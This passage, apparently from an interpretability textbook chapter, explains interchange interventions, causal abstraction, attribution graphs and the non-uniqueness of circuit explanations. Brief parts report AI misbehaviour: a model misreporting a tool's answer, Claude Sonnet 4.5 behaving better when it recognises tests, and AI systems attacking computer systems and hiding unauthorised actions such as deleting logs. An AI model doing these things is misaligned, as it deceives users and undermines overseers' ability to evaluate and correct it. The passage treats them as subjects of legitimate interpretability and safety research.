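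The attribution graph could have contradicted the descriptions, for example by showing no sign of 491 until after the tool had replied. The two methods agreed, which makes the account of where the answer came from considerably more credible, even though the graph depends on feature labels that themselves need checking. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. The graph did not test that interpretation.

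## Testing whether a model follows a particular algorithm

Researchers can test whether a model follows a particular algorithm by writing down the algorithm and looking for its intermediate quantities inside the model. They can also trace the model's computation on one input and try to recognise an algorithm in it.

### Starting from a hypothesis

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might compute *a* + *b* first and then add *c*, or compute *b* + *c* first and then add *a*. The total is the same either way, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which algorithm the network uses.

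An *interchange intervention* can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. It is a form of activation patching in which researchers replace a state in one run (the base) with the corresponding state from another run (the source), then check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Suppose a network computes *a* + *b* + *c*, with base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 1, 1). If the swapped state holds *a* + *b*, its value changes from 3 to 5, and the network adds the base's *c* to output 8. If the state holds *b* + *c*, its value changes from 5 to 2, and the network adds the base's *a* to output 3.

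These inputs also distinguish several other possibilities:

| What the swapped state holds | Value in base | Value in source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| *c* | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| *a* + *b* | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| *a* + *c* | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| *b* + *c* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An output of 6 would be ambiguous, because swapping a state that the network ignores would also leave the total at 6.

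One pair of inputs could give the predicted output by luck, so researchers test many. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{pairs with matching outputs}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

Even with a perfect score, the state might hold *a* and *b* separately. Such a state would also give 8 in the example, because the swap would copy both numbers. To rule this out, researchers can look for a smaller part of the state that holds *a* alone, which would give 9 when swapped. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports this kind of check on two tasks where the score was perfect. In one task, the network judged whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". The state that seemed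 to hold this relation turned out to consist of parts that identified the individual words. In the other task, about whether two things are equal, the state could not be split this way.

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. A mapping $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second mapping $\omega$ translates interventions. The two models must then satisfy

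$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. On the left, researchers intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and run the algorithm. In the example, both sides give 8.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network. To specify that, researchers also require each algorithm variable to correspond to its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups.

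### Finding the state to swap

Trained networks rarely give each quantity its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds 3*s* − 4*c* and another holds 4*s* + 3*c*, where *s* = *a* + *b*. A later layer multiplies the second neuron by 7, subtracts the first and divides by 25, which always gives *s* + *c*. The two neurons hold (−3, 21) for the base input and (11, 23) for the source. Swapping only the first neuron changes the output to 5.44, and swapping only the second changes it to 6.56. Neither output matches any algorithm in the table. But swapping the part of the activation along the direction (3, 4) gives (3, 29) and an output of exactly 8.

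*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions by training. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and lets the network continue. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely. Researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs. The original method required them to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

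Geiger and his co-authors describe a network that had learned to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects were the same in both pairs or different in both. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The researchers found no grouping of individual neurons that fitted this algorithm, but they did find a fit after rotating the network's activation space. The rotation let them match each step of the algorithm to a combination of neurons.

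Dalton's more successful method for moving the carry in Olmo also learned which part of an activation to swap, but it rarely produced the predicted answer. Even if it had usually done so, the result would have needed checking, because a trained search may find a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this makes the definition too weak. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

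The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

The addition example shows roughly why this is enough. If the activation still identifies the input as (1, 2, 3), a flexible mapping can compute *a* + *b* and output the result as a coordinate. After the swap, the mapping only has to find an activation that makes the network output 8. It could do the same for *b* + *c*, so both algorithms would get a perfect score. Because the mapping would have done the addition, the test would not show the order in which the network adds.

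Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings, using small reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations fitted the obvious algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which could suggest that the network computes the two comparisons early. With the flexible mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even when the network being tested had random weights.

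They also tested Pythia models of several sizes on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then uses that order to choose one. The flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. Rotations gave a nearly perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

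These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But they show that a mapping may be hard to find even when it exists. One proposed algorithm for the pairs task copied the first object and did everything else in one step. It never scored much above 50% with any mapping, probably because the mappings were still too small.

In another experiment, the test sentences contained none of the names used to train the mapping, and accuracy was low. Sutter and colleagues suggest that a mapping's ability to generalise may separate real understanding of a network from memorised patterns. They advise using linear mappings, such as rotations, when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. The same problem arose in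 the debate over powerful probes.

Geiger and colleagues reply that an unrestricted match is still informative, because researchers can use it to work out how to change the network to get any effect the algorithm predicts. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. But the match may explain very little. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training, and a mapping tailored to known cases is unlikely to do that.

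They therefore propose to restrict mappings according to how well the resulting explanation generalises. For example, they describe work by Huang and colleagues on models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when irrelevant details changed, such as the currency changing from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. This is a reason to prefer linear mappings that doesn't depend on how well they fit the proposed algorithm. Another reason is that later layers can easily use information stored linearly. But some small networks store information in other ways, so failing to find the algorithm with linear mappings doesn't rule it out.

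The reply works only if researchers choose the restriction before they see which mapping gives the result they want. They can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score is not evidence about what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations, which are linear, sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so linear mappings need this control too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can pass the same test, so a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out others.

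### Starting from the network

An interchange test can only find an algorithm that someone has thought of. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that instead starts from what a model computes on a single prompt and draws it as an *attribution graph*. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

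A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

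$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

Here $a_k$ lists how active the features of layer $k$ are, $W_{k\to\ell}$ contains the weights with which they contribute to layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. These tests excluded easy cases, in which the original model's confidence was above 80%.

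To match the original model on a particular prompt, researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features produce 8, the error term is 2. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses.

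With attention fixed, the influences on each feature add up. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 3 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the researchers remove the features and connections that matter least for the output. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand and label the groups.

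The finished graph is a hypothesis, because the original model may work differently from its replacement. The researchers test it by intervening on the original. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This supports the two-step path, but a description of the model as simply working out the state first would leave out the direct path.

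Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions by intervening on many pairs of features. The rank correlation between a feature's estimated influence on another and the measured effect of removing it was 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of steps are therefore less reliable than single connections. Some of the agreement is automatic because the interventions hold the activations in a range of layers at chosen values, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's final output.

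The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they cover only a small part of what the model does. Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For example, when Claude completed "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that an earlier "Sally" in the text mattered, but not how the model had found it.

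The transcoder can also hide the order of steps, which matters when testing whether a model follows a particular algorithm. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer included a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" in turn over several layers, it won't show that.

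### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually clear case because researchers can test a feature on every problem it might respond to. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before that, they had made several labelling mistakes, such as thinking that a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum that ends in 5.

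For 36 + 59, the graph showed parallel paths. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths gave 95, the only number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92.

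The feature for the endings 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table. The model needs this intermediate step because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Let $f(x,y)$ be the amount by which the digits $x$ and $y$ exceed that threshold. Each digit makes its own separate contribution, so

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

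A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

Interventions on Claude largely agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including the features for sums near 92. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact answers. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path but did not affect the last digit.

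When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process.

The answer of 98 is consistent with carrying, because the school method also gives 98 if the 6 becomes a 9. The stronger evidence against carrying is that the size path stayed intact, since losing the units digit in the school method would remove the carry and lower the tens. A more decisive test would replace the features for the endings 6 and 9 with those for a pair that needs no carry, such as 1 and 2. The answer should then be 93 if the paths are parallel, because it would be near 92 and end in 3, or 83 if the model carries.

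The finding is also compatible with Yan's result that probes can read the carry from Llama's activations. An estimate of the total and the exact last digit together determine whether there was a carry, so a probe could detect the carry even in a model that never uses it as a separate step.

Some of the same features work outside plain sums. Claude used the one for 6 and 9 to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A feature identified on simple sums therefore also predicted the effect of an intervention in quite different text, which is the kind of generalisation Geiger and colleagues want from an explanation.

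Ameisen and colleagues discuss two studies of other models that reached similar conclusions by different methods. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and described arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent a number's size together with its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 (which gives the last digit) and 100.

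### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

A model might represent a likely last word for a line without using it to write the line. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning: the model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must affect what the model writes.

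To test the second condition, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, and Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The words before the ending also changed, because Claude had used "like" partly to lead up to "rabbit". In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For instance, a poem about a silver moon gained a "lone white rabbit".

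In the carrot poem, the injection had an effect only at the line break. This is evidence against the usual objection to steering, that the added feature simply makes the word more likely, because in that case the injection should also have worked closer to the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" is further evidence because it changes a feature that was active in the normal run.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. This may be because Claude does not always plan, or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. The case study therefore supports the claim that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it, but not that it writes all its verse this way.

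Later experiments on newer Claude models also found rhymes that the model had prepared before starting the line. These experiments used the Jacobian lens and edited descriptions of activations, so the finding doesn't depend on one transcoder. However, Nanda tried and failed to reproduce the poetry result on Qwen, so it is unclear how far it extends to other models.

### Later checks on attribution graphs

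Anthropic released its tracing tools, and others have since built their own. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B whose graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without starting from an error term. The completeness score also counts partly explained nodes, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. These results show that the method works outside Anthropic, but neither score tests whether the original model uses the same steps as its replacement.

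*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a readable feature in a transcoder might correspond to nothing in the original model. Researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, and two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. This is Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence again, applied to a model and its replacement.

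Interventions answer part of the objection. As the paper acknowledges, the features belong to the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect of changing them in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changes the line that Claude writes, so something at that point in Claude must affect the rhyme, even if the transcoder is inaccurate elsewhere. The objection still applies fully to the many connections in each graph that nobody has tested this way.

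## Checking whether a different explanation fits equally well

Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations can pass the same tests. Statisticians face this problem when they estimate quantities from data. If they know only that two numbers add up to 10, they can't find out whether the numbers are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6 by measuring the sum again. They call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests.

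### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes OR and AND of the inputs, then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

Even someone who has settled on the first algorithm may be unable to tell where its steps are. Suppose a network with inputs $a$ and $b$ has two hidden neurons with the values

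$$n_1=a+b,\qquad n_2=\max(0,\;2(a+b)-1)$$

and outputs $3n_1-2n_2$.

| Inputs that are 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We can read the first neuron as OR, counting it as on whenever its value is above 0, and the second as AND, counting it as on only when its value is 3. We can also swap the roles, reading the first as AND, on only when its value is 2, and the second as OR, on whenever its value is above 0. Under both readings, the output is 1 exactly when OR is on and AND is off.

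An interchange intervention distinguishes between the two readings. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give the first neuron its value from (1, 0), the output becomes 3. The first reading predicts a 1 because OR has turned on, while the second predicts a 0 because a value of 1 is too low to turn AND on. If we count any output above one half as a 1, the first reading is correct here and for every other combination of the two neurons' values.

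*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search for such rivals in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which had learned XOR. The researchers tested every possible circuit by cutting out the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave every answer correctly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. These readings only had to fit normal runs, as both readings in the example do, so interventions might eliminate many of them.

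A second search started from algorithms and included interventions. The researchers counted 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates in a network of this depth. They tested two of these algorithms, looking for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values and requiring a perfect interchange score. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network, including some for each.

These totals combine two kinds of difference between explanations. Two explanations may describe the same algorithm but place its steps in different neurons. Both can be right, because a network may compute OR twice, just as a program may contain two copies of a routine. The only mistake would be to call either copy the sole place where the network computes OR. Explanations that describe different algorithms conflict more deeply, because they differ on which intermediate quantities the network computes.

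### Why the number of explanations changes

The researchers repeated both searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had just one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

The likely reason is that a larger network offers many more combinations of connections. With two neurons in each hidden layer, a network has 10 connections and about 1,000 possible sets of them. With five, it has 40 connections and about a trillion possible sets. The researchers had also considered that a larger network might leave most of its neurons idle, which would reduce the number of explanations. If that happened, it did not reverse the trend.

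The number fell when a network of fixed size had to compute several gates at once, though only up to four gates. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently and so have less spare capacity for a second copy of anything. They did not test whether this was the cause.

A language model is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so we can't tell from the two trends what to expect. One hint comes from a somewhat larger network that the researchers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

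### Different circuits for rare and common words

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run a search several times and compare the circuits it finds. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this for a copying task on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each input contained five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the sixth. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they ran the search on three fresh samples, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

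The search program, ACDC, tests each connection between a model's components. It removes a connection if replacing its signal with the signal from an altered prompt barely changes the output.

The results looked like evidence that models process rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

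Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band and measured accuracy on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 97% as much as their own in the largest model and 81% as much in the smallest. Only 1–2% of the band-specific connections appeared consistently when the researchers repeated the search on new samples, so most of them probably reflect chance. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the bands were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

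One result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92.1% of the answers right on more common words, but circuits found with more common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a second task, on matching verbs to their subjects, the rarer-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference in accuracy was usually reversed.

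To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. With one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt; with the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same search and tests then detected the difference.

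This is good evidence that different circuits in Pythia do the same job. The tests would miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, as well as any specialisation in individual features or token positions. Several explanations of how the shared connections do the copying also remain possible.

### Different settings for the same model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the model and task fixed and varied the analysis to address a practical question. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and a circuit could supply part of that documentation. But the documentation would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tool with other reasonable settings, would have written something incompatible.

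Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small using the sentences about Mary and John, and varied seven choices, including the replacement values, the measure of success, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. All the options came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late).

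Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the circuit was large and mainly in early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The next, that it was small and mainly in late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Some of the disagreement was only about size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%. For random circuits of matching sizes, the statements differed 38.2% of the time, so the search finds something real about the model, though not reliably enough for an official document.

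Bayat Makou and colleagues' result suggests the reply that these circuits are different samples from one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, but circuits can often agree by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on 60% of sentences, independently of each other, will agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Mahale therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The circuits' kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

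That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the circuits represent different algorithms. A third of them had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Two incomplete pieces of one mechanism could easily fail on different sentences. This is a weaker explanation for the larger circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time and still had low kappas. Their few errors might depend on which minor connections the search left out, though.

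The two studies are therefore compatible. A careful procedure can find the same mechanism across different inputs, while changing the procedure yields different fragments of that mechanism or much poorer approximations of it. Mahale's result covers only one model and one task.

### Neurons that can stand in for each other

Yavuz's study of capital cities found that setting 12 neurons to zero mattered but swapping in their values from other questions did not. In the second part of the study, he asked three small models questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify the character as Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "Simba".

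The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. The experiment follows an example in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, where removing 18 neurons from a much larger model also changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The whole group was rarely needed to change the answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

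Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split means little, but simple arithmetic predicts more pairs when the lead is small. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3, any four neurons can change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap.

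So the existence of two separate sets may reflect how close the model was to changing its answer more than how it reached that answer. Both sets contain neurons that push the answer in the same direction, so they aren't rival algorithms, and the experiment doesn't show how the model identifies Simba. Part of the effect was also disruption, since values from two-step questions unrelated to Simba typically reduced the lead by about 85–92%.

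### How to look for a rival

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices, though some choices matter much more than others. In Mahale's study, fixing the random seed reduced the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the measure of success reduced it to 59.4%. A circuit that reappears with twenty different seeds may therefore still depend heavily on how the researchers measured success.

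Testing an explanation on different prompts shows how widely it applies. The neurons that Yavuz selected for one question had almost the same effect when he rephrased it, but little effect on other two-step questions. They help explain how the model answers that question, but there is no reason yet to call them its mechanism for two-step reasoning.

A conclusion can also depend on the replacement values, as it did for the neurons in the study of capitals, and on the rules for testing a circuit. Many studies keep everything a selected component sends out, including signals along connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can make a circuit's accuracy appear as much as 85 percentage points higher than when only the selected connections remain.

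Researchers should also test their method on a network whose algorithm they already know, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with the copying and memorising rules. If a method gives the same explanation for networks built to work differently, its explanation of an unfamiliar network is weak evidence of how that network works.

In the XOR study, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and an extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. A better approach is to find an experiment for which the competing explanations predict different results, and to write down those predictions before running it. In the two-neuron example, one swap was enough because one explanation predicted a 1 and the other a 0. Mahale fixed the plan and criteria in advance and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

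*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should test each finding against specific alternative explanations and state how uncertain it is. The usual comparison, with random neurons, is a weak test. The paper's example is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number.

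If several explanations still fit the evidence, researchers can still claim whatever those explanations have in common. Someone with only the normal runs of the two-neuron network could not tell which neuron computes AND, but under both explanations, one neuron separates (1, 1) from the other inputs.

### Does it matter if a rival fits?

On a *pragmatic* view, an explanation only has to predict what the model will do or help people control it. If two explanations do this equally well, we can use either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that Wu and colleagues took this view in the dispute over dormant pathways, when they argued that their method's explanations remained useful for prediction and control. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

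On a *realist* view, a claim about a process is false if the model works in another way, however useful the claim may be. Someone who says that Claude adds by carrying the one is wrong if it combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, even if both accounts predict the same answer to every sum. A realist can accept that a model has two sets of neurons that do the same job, in which case the true account includes both.

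Pragmatists and realists often have reason to run the same experiments. Rival explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried, so a pragmatist who plans to rely on an explanation in new conditions has a reason to find out which rival is right. If no foreseeable use depends on the difference, a pragmatist can stop testing, but a realist should still say that the question is open.

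Two leading laboratories have moved towards practical goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for developing artificial general intelligence safely, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to track a real goal.

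Their example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests but had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The result was useful to the auditors even though nobody fully understood how the model recognises a test.

Nanda and colleagues also criticise their own earlier work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks rebuild activations, without knowing how much accuracy they needed or what an improvement meant. They learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

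This is an argument about how to do research, and it doesn't commit them to the view that an explanation is true because it is useful. They credit the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" and say they can't rule out that the more ambitious goal would be achievable with more time. One reader objected that planning around foreseeable benefits discourages the deepest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what theirs would lead to. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on a metric, only work that does well on the metric survives, whether or not it produces understanding.

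The ambitious programme still has defenders, including Cammarata, who argues that researchers misread early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, they could study a network's neurons directly, without a substitute such as a sparse autoencoder, which would remove one source of error. But even a neuron they understand can have more than one possible role in an algorithm, as both neurons in the XOR example do.

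Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is the need to investigate why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

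Prediction and control may not be enough for these investigations. Lindsey writes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a model deletes a log file. It may have done so to hide its actions, or because it classified the file as clutter. The same steering vector might prevent the deletion in both cases, but an investigator who reports the wrong reason has given a false account of what happened.

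## Measuring how knowledge is organised inside a model

Two models can give the same answers, and even follow the same algorithm, while their knowledge is organised differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a striking difference of this kind between two networks that draw the same picture.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

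Each network receives the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image. Researchers can make a similar image for any neuron by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there, so they can see everything each neuron does. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked their favourites from 15 images and the program made new ones by altering the networks that drew those favourites. After many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a copy of that network random weights and trained it to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, and the two networks' skulls look identical.

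In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' patterns are irregular through 12 layers, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network raises or lowers the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Similar changes in the trained network just distort the image.

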